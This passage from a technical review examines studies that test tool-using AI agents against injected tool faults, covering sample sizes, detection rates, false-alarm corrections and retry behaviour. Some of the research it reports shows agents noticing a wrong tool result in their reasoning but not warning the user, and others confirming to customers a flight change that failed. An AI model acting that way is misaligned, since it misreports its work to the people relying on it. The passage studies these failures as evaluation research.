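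Gupta tested only one level above zero, λ = 0.2, at which each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of the faults are timeouts and rate limits, and the rest are partial responses, changed data formats and stale data.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the most altered wording. GPT-4o ended at 88.8% and cost 82 times as much. Faults reduced the Gemini agents' reliability by 7.5 points in one design and 10 in the other, and faults and rewording together lowered it to 84.0%. Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but reliability was above that range at every point measured.

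The paper describes the 96.9% as single-run success in one place and as success on both runs without faults in another. Only the first description fits the design, because 96.9% equals 155 successes in 160 runs, and half of those runs had faults switched on. The agents therefore failed in only five of the 160 runs, so the tasks were probably too easy to reveal much about faults.

The comparison of fault types used 80 runs for each. The counts below follow from the published rates.

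| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that agents have trouble waiting and retrying. This may be true, but the evidence is five failures against one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Gupta also compares each fault with the mixture rather than with clean runs. Because the mixture did less damage than rate limits alone, Gupta suggests that agents may adapt better to varied faults, but a mixture of mild and severe faults would be expected to fall between the two anyway.

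### ReAct and Reflexion

The two agent designs are ReAct and Reflexion. A ReAct agent writes a short thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it finishes. After a failure, a Reflexion agent also writes down what went wrong and uses the note in its next attempt, which might help when a tool breaks.

Gupta found the opposite. At λ = 0.2, ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%), but the paper gives no criterion for a successful recovery. The difference is 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +31, so the data are compatible with no difference. This interval is too narrow, because it treats every fault as independent when many came from the same 20 tasks. The final outcomes were closer, as ReAct with Gemini succeeded in 72 of 80 runs with the most heavily altered wording and Reflexion in 69.

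Reflection could plausibly hurt in two ways. Reflexion agents made 1.8 extra calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct, and each extra call can meet another fault. A Reflexion agent may also note after a timeout that a tool is broken, when the fault has cleared by the next call. But the test also favours quick retries. Gupta's injector returns the error for a recoverable fault without running the tool, as in version B of the flight-booking specification, so an agent gains nothing by stopping to think.

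This evidence is not enough to support Gupta's general claim that simpler agents are more robust. The study compares two designs on easy simulated tasks, uses models that are now old, and publishes the overall comparison of designs only for Gemini. At most, it suggests that reflection brought no visible benefit in these tests.

Newer models appear to handle faults well, although the best-known result comes from a mild test. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions. Most scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults. The injector nominally disrupts 20% of calls, but in the published code the injector also retries each disrupted call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the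 model. An agent that makes 11 calls would encounter no faults in about four runs out of five.

### How many runs

Suppose an evaluator expects a fault to reduce success from 63% to 53%. The standard formula for the number of independent runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates,

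n = 7.84 × (0.233 + 0.249) / 0.01 ≈ 380

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a 20-point fall in success takes about 94 runs per condition, and detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,500. With 80 runs per fault, as in ReliabilityBench, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fault's effect only if the fault reduced success from 97.5% to about 85%.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of 10,140 runs. If those runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.5 points, but it was 1.9, about what 610 independent runs would give. Kimi-K3's runs gave about as much precision as 1,020 independent runs. By the same arithmetic, differences between tasks account for about 82% of the variance in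 Opus 5's results and 47% in Kimi-K3's.

A confidence interval has to allow for this. The simplest method is to resample whole tasks. A program draws tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, keeping all the runs of each task together. It calculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues use this method, as does Kraishan. Resampling also shows when a result depends on one or two tasks. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, but a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and nobody had repeated the runs.

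Running the same tasks with and without the fault helps a great deal, because a hard task is hard in both conditions and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the random variation between runs, and the fact that a fault harms some tasks more than others. The number of tasks needed is then

T = 7.84 × (s² + W/m) / d²

where *m* is the number of runs per task in each condition and *d* is the average fall to be detected. *W* is the variance between runs of the same task, added over the two conditions, and *s* is the standard deviation of the fault's effect from task to task. The table below takes the same ten-point fall and assumes that half the total variance lies within tasks (*W* = 0.24), roughly as for Kimi-K3. It also assumes that *s* is 20 points. That value is only a guess, and an evaluator would have to estimate it in a pilot.

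| Runs per task, in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs, in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 |
| 5 | 69 | 345 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 41 | 820 |

Adding tasks increases statistical power more than repeating the same ones. Under these assumptions, a study needs at least 32 tasks to reach 80% power, however many times it runs each one. Running each task once requires the fewest total runs, but it doesn't let the evaluator identify unstable tasks or estimate pass^k. Running about 70 tasks five times each is a reasonable compromise. If the fault fires in only some of the runs, the evaluator needs a larger sample.

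*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a simpler paired comparison. It sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, or never, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that the agent solves on every run in one setting but not in the other. If a fault has no effect, the number of tasks that become consistently solved should be about the same as the number that stop being consistently solved. The test is easy to explain but discards information. A task that drops from five successes out of five to four counts the same as one that drops to zero, and a task that drops from four to zero doesn't count at all. The paper therefore also compares the number of successes on each task.

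### Tasks the agent fails without a fault

Agents fail some tasks even when no fault is injected. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra never solved 147 of the 507 tasks. A fault can't lower the success rate on these tasks, so including them in the average makes the fault look less harmful. If a fault halves the success rate on each of the other 360 tasks, the overall average falls by only 71% as much as the average for those 360.

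SSCBench tests only tasks that the agent first solved with no fault injected. But a single clean success may be luck. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs on each of 50 tasks and in half of clean runs on each of another 50. After one clean run of each task, about 45 of the first group and 25 of the second pass the screening. If the agent runs those 70 again, still with no fault, it succeeds on only about 76%. An evaluator who assumes a baseline of 100% would wrongly attribute that 24-point loss to the fault. Evaluators can avoid this error by using one set of clean runs for screening and a fresh set to measure the baseline.

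Exclusion also limits the result to tasks the agent can already do, and it complicates comparisons between agents. If the evaluator drops only the tasks that an agent never solved in 20 runs, Astra keeps 360 tasks and Kimi-K3 keeps 476, and Kimi-K3's set probably includes harder ones. Using only the tasks kept for both agents makes the comparison fairer, but that set is easier than what either agent would face in use.

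The alternative is to keep every task and compare the agent with its own performance without faults. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under faults by accuracy without them and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 60% to 54% both score 0.9, although the first loses nine successes per hundred runs and the second loses six. The ratio can also overstate the robustness of a weak agent that solves only short tasks, where faults have fewer chances to occur. The cap introduces a smaller, downward bias. An agent unaffected by faults will score slightly above its fault-free accuracy in some experiments and slightly below it in others. Because the cap removes only the high results, the agent's average ratio falls below 1.

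Kraishan compares runs individually, counting a recovery when a run with an injected fault ends in the same state as a clean run by the same model on the same task. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model could not do the task anyway, but it also counts a repeated wrong result as a recovery. For example, if the agent wrongly booked a Friday flight in its clean run, it counts as recovered from a timeout if it books Friday again, but not if it books the correct Thursday flight. Even two clean runs often end in different states, so the highest realistic score is well below 100%. Kraishan therefore compares the recovery rate with the rate at which clean runs match each other.

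If evaluators publish the number of successes for every task, both with and without injected faults, readers can choose which tasks to count. The main result can then cover all tasks, and a second figure can cover only those the agent solved in a separate set of fault-free runs.

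## Measuring whether the agent noticed

Success rates measure how much harm a fault does, but not where the agent went wrong. An agent that presents a truncated list of flights as complete may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and failed to mention it. The first agent needs to read its results more carefully, and the second needs to report what it finds. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to measure detection separately from recovery, which requires deciding what counts as noticing.

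### A broken calculator

In an early experiment on this question, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with answers from a broken calculator. Each answer was the correct result with one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign flipped, and no error message appeared. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems without a calculator, 99% with a working one and 23% with the broken one. Gemini 1.5 was the least affected, solving 90% without a calculator and 84% with the broken one. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

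The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones, and GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the 600 correctly. Even if it accepted every correct output, it must have rejected 58% of the wrong ones, far more than the 23% of problems it had solved with the broken calculator. The question may explain part of this improvement, because being asked to judge the output suggests that it could be wrong.

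When the prompt warned that the calculator could make mistakes, the smaller models also rejected many correct outputs, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a model can recognise errors. The models rejected an output more often when more of its characters had changed, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower the detection rate by changing how the result is corrupted.

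### Four faults in 24 tasks

Nobody asks an agent mid-task whether it accepts each result, so Kraishan studied what agents do unprompted, using 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. The tasks have a median of five user messages.

The injector breaks one tool call per run. It reports a timeout or an unavailable tool, rejects an argument as if someone had renamed the parameter, or returns a wrong value without an error. To create this last kind of fault, a silent fault, it changes a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field, and leaves the format intact.

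Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which works through the problem at length before answering, and an "instruct" counterpart, which doesn't. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. All six are weaker than the best models available when the study appeared in October 2026. Each model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice without one, for 240 runs per model. The Claude pair then repeated all its runs with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920.

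The timeout fired in 99% of its runs and the silent fault in 97%. The other two faults fire only when the agent calls one particular tool, and they fired in 71% and 74% of their runs. Kraishan excluded the 226 runs in which the fault never fired, so for those two faults the remaining runs depended partly on the agent's choices. The fairest comparison is between the timeout and the silent fault, because both fired in almost every run, at a median of step two.

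A language model judged whether the agent had treated a tool result as a problem. It read one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether the run contained a fault. In runs without a fault, it judged a call from the middle of the run. Kraishan also coded a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 79 of 92 runs (86%). Two coders would often agree by guessing, so researchers usually report κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. κ was 0.69, which is good enough for large differences between conditions but rather weak for small ones. An earlier scheme, which had a separate category for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away, reached a κ of only 0.47, and Kraishan bases no claims on it.

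In the table below, a run counts as recovered if it ends in the same state as a clean run, and extra steps are counted relative to clean runs.

| Condition | Runs analysed | Detected | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 (306 for detection) | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
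| Wrong value, no error | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents detected the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, although each one calls for a different response. The rate for the silent fault was 32.5 points lower. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, because there were only 24 tasks, but even the upper end is well below the rate for explicit faults. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result. This is slightly too strong. Agents reported a problem far more often after a wrong value than after a correct one, so they must sometimes have checked the content.

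The 26.8% for clean runs covers only calls that worked. In the other 78 clean runs, the judged call returned a genuine error from the simulated service, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged 90% of these errors. Kraishan was right to exclude these runs from the false alarms. Some of the remarks included in the 26.8% may also have been reasonable, for example if a correct result showed that an account held too little money for the next step.

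### Noticing and recovering

Only the missing tool lowered recovery clearly below the 63.3% for clean runs, to 39.9%. The meaning of that drop depends on whether the tool came back. Kraishan writes that calls after the fault behave normally, but later describes the lost tool as a fault no retry can undo. If the tool was available again, many agents gave up on it too early. If it stayed missing, some tasks may have had no correct ending, and the low figure is weak evidence about the agents.

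The silent fault hardly changed recovery, even though agents missed it in 41% of runs. It may still have caused errors that the recovery measure misses, because the measure compares only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a fare of 60 euros instead of the true 130 and only passes it on to the customer, the database is unaffected and the run counts as recovered. According to Kraishan's review of earlier work, silent faults lowered recovery the most in ToolMaze, another benchmark with injected faults.

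Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the problem and 55.7% of the runs in which they didn't. Pooling the faults hides any benefit of noticing, because agents usually noticed a missing tool but often failed to recover from it, while they often missed a wrong value but reached the usual end state anyway. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed. This ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically clear when Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

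After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs. They nearly always changed the arguments, and fewer than 2% of runs had three or more identical calls in a row. Each run was limited to 15 tool calls, and 27% of all runs reached that limit, so some agents may have run out before they finished recovering.

### Reasoning models

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on 450 matched pairs of runs and found that the reasoning models checked their results less carefully.

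| Measure | Reasoning minus instruct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault | −9.3 points | −14.3 to −5.3 |
| Changed the next action | +10.4 points | +5.6 to +15.7 |
| Recovered | −2.4 points | −9.3 to +4.5 |

The reasoning models reported fewer problems, but they more often switched to a different tool or different arguments after a fault. The two groups recovered about equally often. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3, where detection differed by 16.6 points. The Claude difference was 6.2 points and disappeared in one of the two analyses, and the DeepSeek difference could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness did not run.

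Kraishan suggests that long reasoning helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check a returned value. The judge worked from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and said nothing counted as not noticing. A simpler explanation may therefore be that reasoning models dealt with the discrepancy without mentioning it and went straight to a different call, which would lower their detection score and raise their score for changed actions, as in the table. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. A changed action also isn't always an improvement, since the right response to many faults is to repeat the same call.

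### Correcting for false alarms

Agents also treated 26.8% of sound results as problems. The detection rates above have to be read against this false alarm rate, because an agent that treats every result as a problem will detect every fault. There is a standard way to remove these false alarms.

Suppose the agent truly detects a share *D* of the faults. On the rest, it still reports a problem at the false-alarm rate *F*, just as it would with no fault. The observed detection rate is then

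H = D + (1 − D) × F

and solving for *D* gives

D = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For explicit faults, D = (0.913 − 0.268) / 0.732 = 0.88. For silent faults, D = (0.588 − 0.268) / 0.732 = 0.44. The correction lowers the explicit-fault rate by about 3 points and the silent-fault rate by about 15, so the gap between them grows from 32.5 points to 44.

The corrected rate for silent faults is also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 17.8% to 36.5%, which alone would put *D* anywhere from 50% down to 35%. The false-alarm rate also comes from the middle of clean runs, whereas the silent fault typically occurred at the second call, where agents may raise false alarms more or less often.

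The formula comes from experiments on perception. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of human vision, gives its usual justification, which is that guessing is independent of detection. The formula also treats detection as all or nothing. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) explains why most perception researchers now reject that assumption. They prefer signal detection theory, in which every stimulus, including noise, produces an impression of some strength, and the observer reports a signal when the impression passes a threshold. When observers lower their threshold, both their correct detections and their false alarms increase. If detection were all or nothing, a plot of one against the other would be a straight line, but experiments with people usually give a curve.

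The choice of method can affect the result a good deal. In *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024) trained seven mice to signal whether they had seen a faint flash. The faintest flash a mouse could see appeared to vary 13-fold between animals with the correction for guessing, but sixfold with signal detection theory. The estimates corrected for guessing also depended strongly on how readily each mouse reported a flash.

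Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In Kraishan's data, d′ is 1.98 for explicit faults and 0.84 for silent ones. In more familiar terms, if half of all results were faulty and the agent leaned neither towards complaint nor towards acceptance, it would classify 84% of results correctly when the faults were explicit and 66% when they were silent.

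An automatic fault detector shows how the two methods differ. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a program that checks tool results against rules. In one test, the program flagged about 46% of the injected faults and 1.39% of clean workflows. After the correction for guessing, its detection rate is 45%, practically the same as the 44% for Kraishan's agents on silent faults. But its d′ is 2.1, against 0.84 for the agents. The faults were different, so these figures can't rank the program against the agents. Still, the agents questioned more than a quarter of the sound results, which would matter to anyone who had to respond to the alarms.

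We don't yet know which model fits language-model agents better. An evaluator could find out by varying how suspicious an agent's instructions make it, then plotting its detection rate against its false-alarm rate. Until someone does this, the two raw rates are more useful than either corrected figure, since readers can calculate both corrected figures from them.

### Whether the agent could have known

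A detection rate also includes faults that are impossible to detect, and the correction does not fix this. Tests of Kraishan's injector confirmed that it had changed the value, but did not check whether the agent had access to anything that contradicted the new one. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the tank's capacity, but it may have no way to tell that a share price is 20% too high. If only 60% of the altered results left a clue, an agent that truly detected 44% of all faults would have detected 73% of the detectable ones.

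*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It defines *counterevidence* as an observation that refutes the false claim the injector planted, and sets five conditions for it. The table applies these conditions to the false success message in the flight-booking task, where the booking still shows Tuesday.

| Condition | What it requires | An observation that fails it |
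|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the one that made the false claim | An old itinerary in the customer's email |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | A look-up of another passenger's booking |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | A look-up made before the attempted change |
| Independence | The injector has not altered it to match the false claim | A look-up that the injector has also changed to Thursday |
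| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent knows about the task and tools, it contradicts the claim | A look-up that shows the passenger's name but not the date |

It is easy to misjudge whether an agent has seen sufficient evidence to notice a fault. In one fault, an order record shows the wrong option for an item a customer bought. The shop's product record lists the options that exist, but it contradicts the order only once the agent knows which variant the customer bought. An evaluator who counted every product look-up as counterevidence would blame the agent for ignoring a contradiction it had not yet seen.

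He and colleagues admit a case to the benchmark only if a permitted sequence of calls would show the agent counterevidence before it first uses the affected fact, so the agent always has a chance to discover the fault. Whether it does depends on the run, so they also record when the counterevidence arrived and when the agent first used the fact in a message or a tool call. The counterevidence can arrive before that first use, after it, or never. A run *adopts* the fault if the agent at any point speaks or acts as though the false claim were true, but using the value only to check it doesn't count.

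The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, in the airline and retail environments of τ-bench. Five models made 1,191 runs with a fault, and each model was tested only on cases it had already solved without a fault. The results below use the first run of each case.

For two of the faults, the tool result that contained the false value also contained evidence against it, so a lack of evidence can't explain why agents adopted the error. One fault moved a passenger's return date earlier, so that it conflicted with the date of the outbound flight, and all 149 runs adopted the wrong date. The other changed the category of a payment method but left its identifier, which showed the true category, and 89 of 150 runs (59%) adopted the error.

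### A false success message

In the fourth fault, the injector blocks a reservation update, but the agent receives a message saying it succeeded. The agent can detect this only by reading the reservation again. The table shows when agents did so in 141 runs, with counts calculated from the percentages in He et al.

| Model | Saw the unchanged reservation before first using the false claim | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it | Runs |
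|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| All models | 57 | 27 | 57 | 141 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 17 | 27 | 57 | 101 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs (72%). In 57 runs, the agent saw contrary evidence before it had relied on the false claim, and it adopted the fault in 17 of these (30%). Agents adopted the fault in all 84 other runs. This is unsurprising because their only evidence at that point was the tool's report that the update had worked. The 72% figure is therefore not the rate at which agents accepted a false claim despite contrary evidence.

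The models differed mainly in whether they read the reservation back. GPT-5.6 Luna did so every time and adopted the fault in one of 29 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never did and adopted it in all 30. DeepSeek's result doesn't show how it would treat a contradiction, because it never saw one. Not checking is still a failing, at least when a customer is about to rely on the answer, but the remedy is to get the model to check routinely, not to make it better at recognising conflicting information. The comparison also can't prove that seeing the evidence prevented the errors, since agents may have been more careful in other ways in the runs where they checked.

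Small changes to the interface had a large effect on whether agents looked at the evidence. He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again and repeated the test on 115 matched runs with four of the models. Agents had seen the evidence in time in 54 runs before the change and in none afterwards. The number of runs in which agents adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115. The models and the fault were the same, so an evaluator who reported only the adoption rate would have attributed the difference to the models rather than the cue. The timing can vary even when nothing changes. Of the 89 combinations of model and case that He and colleagues ran more than once, 11 moved from one timing category to another.

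An agent may also notice too late. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived after the agent first used the false claim, the agent no longer endorsed the claim at the end. Of the 17 agents that had seen the evidence first and relied on the claim anyway, 14 still endorsed it. A measure taken at the end of the run would score the late discoveries as successes, although the customer had already heard that the flight was changed. Kraishan's judge has the opposite bias. It reads only the agent's next remark, so it misses an agent that catches the error three calls later.

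Finding these moments in a trajectory is hard to automate. Three human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a run had adopted the fault (κ = 0.97). He et al. then gave the same trajectories to a language-model judge, along with a description of the fault and the evidence against it. When a run contained a fault that the agent had not adopted, the judge wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 cases it classified, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. It seems to have detected that something was wrong in the run and attributed it to the agent. Testing a judge only on clean runs would therefore miss much of its error, so evaluators should also test it on runs in which the agent resisted the fault.

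### Noticing without saying so

He and colleagues count only evidence that the environment delivers during the task, but a model can sometimes also recognise a wrong result from its own knowledge. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do this. They asked 14 models questions without tools, three times each, and kept those each model got right at least twice. Then they let the model use a tool and planted a plausible wrong answer in the result. The models gave the wrong answer to 56.4% of these questions when the tool was web search and 33.5% when it was a program that ran their calculations. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so 33% to 40% of the time.

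Accepting a wrong tool result is a worse mistake on some questions than on others. If a model remembers one head of government and a search returns another, trusting the search is often sensible, since the office may have changed hands. But on facts that never change, models also replaced their correct answers with the wrong ones from the search more than half the time. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named another animal after reading altered search results. Arithmetic answers don't go out of date either, and the model can redo the calculation.

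The models' written reasoning shows that many of them had noticed. When the two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong search result or calculation warned the user. A judge that read only the final answers would have concluded that the models almost never noticed. The GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 15% of such runs, but they may have noticed more often, because their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning.

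An agent can also show doubt through its actions. Nearly every model that Yang and colleagues tested ran more calculations when the results were wrong than when they were right. Extra calculations are useful evidence because they don't depend on what the agent writes, but they aren't proof, since a wrong value can also lead to extra work without making the agent suspicious.

### Reporting a detection rate

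A reader can interpret a detection rate only if the evaluator also reports the false-alarm rate, how many runs contained evidence of the fault, when that evidence appeared, and whether an agent that noticed the fault but said nothing counts as having detected it. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator runs the flight-booking task 100 times with a change tool that falsely reports success, and 100 times without the fault.

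| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Looked up the booking before telling the customer anything, repeated the change and mentioned the problem | 28 |
| Looked up the booking first and repeated the change without mentioning the problem | 12 |
| Looked up the booking first and still relied on the false success message | 10 |
| Confirmed the change, looked up the booking later and corrected itself | 15 |
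| Confirmed the change, looked up the booking later and did not correct itself | 5 |
| Confirmed the change and never looked up the booking | 30 |
| Reported a problem in a clean run | 4 of 100 |

The evaluator could truthfully report that the agent detected 28% of the faults if only those it mentioned in time count. The rate is 40% if repeating the change also counts as noticing, and 55% if late corrections count too. Among the 50 runs in which the agent saw the evidence before speaking to the customer, the rate is 80%. An airline deciding whether to use the agent would probably care most about the 60 customers who received a false confirmation, including the 15 who later received a correction from the agent.

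## Retrying, correcting the call or stopping

An agent that notices an error still has to decide how to respond. Diagnosis means working out what kind of failure occurred. An evaluator can measure it by the agent's next action, such as repeating the call, correcting it or stopping.

This measure doesn't need a judge to interpret what the agent wrote, but an agent that responds the same way to every error can appear to have diagnosed one. For example, an agent that always gives up after an error will respond correctly when permission is refused. The evaluator should therefore inject several kinds of error at the same point in the same task and check whether the agent's response changes with the kind of error.

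### Error kinds and correct responses

The table adds a typical mistake to each of the four kinds of error that Woo and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind | Example | Correct next action | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, rate limit | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe | Giving up, or changing arguments that were right |
| Fixable | "old_string must not be empty" | Call again with the value the error asks for | Repeating the call unchanged |
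| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user | Calling again, or inventing the result |
| Ambiguous | Missing file, command that ends with an error code | Depends on the task | Treating every case alike |

Some error messages are ambiguous because services use the same words for different problems. Woo and colleagues wrote software that sorts errors by their text, and it leaves "not available" and HTTP 404 ("not found") unsorted because either can describe a temporary or a permanent condition. It also leaves shell command timeouts unsorted, since the command may be too slow and would time out again.

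### What open models do after an error

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All are weaker than the best current models. The team fixed its experimental plans before collecting data, but put only one of them in a public registry. The software that ran the models was deterministic, so the same conversation always produced the same text. When the team reran 666 conversations in its second study, all of them came out identical. If two conversations differ only in how they present a failure, any difference in the model's next action must therefore come from the presentation. However, the results cover only temperature 0.

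The first study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking. In each scenario, a call had just failed. The table shows how often each model took the correct next action when the error stayed in the tool result, where harnesses normally put it. Each figure comes from 60 conversations.

| Model | Repeated the call after a transient error | Corrected a fixable call | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
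|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |

Seven of the eight models repeated the call after fewer than half of transient errors, which makes the perfect stopping scores less impressive. Qwen3-8B almost never retried or corrected a call, so giving up after any error would explain all three of its scores. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and called again after nearly every error.

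The scoring gives no credit to a model that responds to a transient error by telling the user the service is temporarily down, even though this is an honest failure, and a harmless one if the user can try again later.

### Five ways to present the same failure

Woo and colleagues then changed how the conversation presented the failure. Their second study compared five versions.

| Version | Failed call and its error | Addition |
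|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Advice in the tool result | Kept | One sentence of advice after the error |
| Failure removed, note in the old message | Removed | A note at the end of the user's request |
| Failure removed, note in a new message | Removed | The same note in a new user message |
| Failure kept, note in a new message | Kept | The same note in a new user message |

The note names the failed call, quotes the error and ends with the same advice as the second version. For a transient error, the advice is that the same call should now succeed. For a fixable error, it is to change the value named in the error, and for an unrecoverable error, it is to tell the user what happened. Because the advice states the right action, these comparisons measure whether a model follows the advice, not whether it can diagnose the error alone.

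Where the advice appeared made a large difference. In the first study, advice in the tool result raised Qwen3.5-9B's retry rate after transient errors from 30% to 97%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0% to 8%. When the researchers removed the failure and put the advice in the user's request, every model took the correct action in at least 98% of transient and fixable cases.

With a version of the note that gave no advice, most models retried far more often, but Qwen2.5-7B's stopping rate after unrecoverable errors fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's fell to 60%. Moving the error into the user's message seems to have made these two models more likely to call again whatever the error was.

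Removing the failure caused a different problem in the Llama models, which then rarely stopped after an unrecoverable error. With the failure removed and the note, including its advice, in the user's request, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped, and in 55 of 60 conversations it called the same tool until it reached the five-turn limit. An explicit order not to call any tool again had no effect. This model rarely stopped in the unchanged version either, so the results for Llama-3.3-70B are clearer evidence. It stopped in 95% of cases when the conversation was unchanged, 2% when the researchers removed the failure, and 100% when they kept the failure and added the note in a new message.

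Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases when the conversation included both the failed call and the new message, but in none when it included the new message without the failed call. Woo and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the structure of the conversation to decide when to stop, though they don't claim to know the internal cause.

Across all models and error kinds, keeping the failure and adding a new message scored higher than removing the failure and adding the note to the old message, by 3.9 points for the seven smaller models and 5.3 for the six larger ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B account for almost all of this. Without them, the differences are −0.1 and −0.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the failure kept. To predict how an agent will behave in use, evaluators should therefore test it with the harness it will have.

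### Real sessions and benchmarks

The invented scenarios are short, so Woo and colleagues also injected three kinds of error at each of 30 points in six recorded sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent. This gave 90 cases for each version. They tested one smaller and one larger model.

| Version | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21% | 23% |
| Failure removed, note added | 51% | 46% |
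| Failure kept, note in a new message | 56% | 58% |

The best version of the note more than doubled the larger model's rate of correct actions and nearly tripled the smaller model's. The benefit of also keeping the failure is less certain. The difference was statistically clear only for the larger model, and only under a lenient rule that accepted a response if any of its calls was correct. When the researchers rejected responses that also contained other calls, the gap shrank from 12.2 points to 6.7, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

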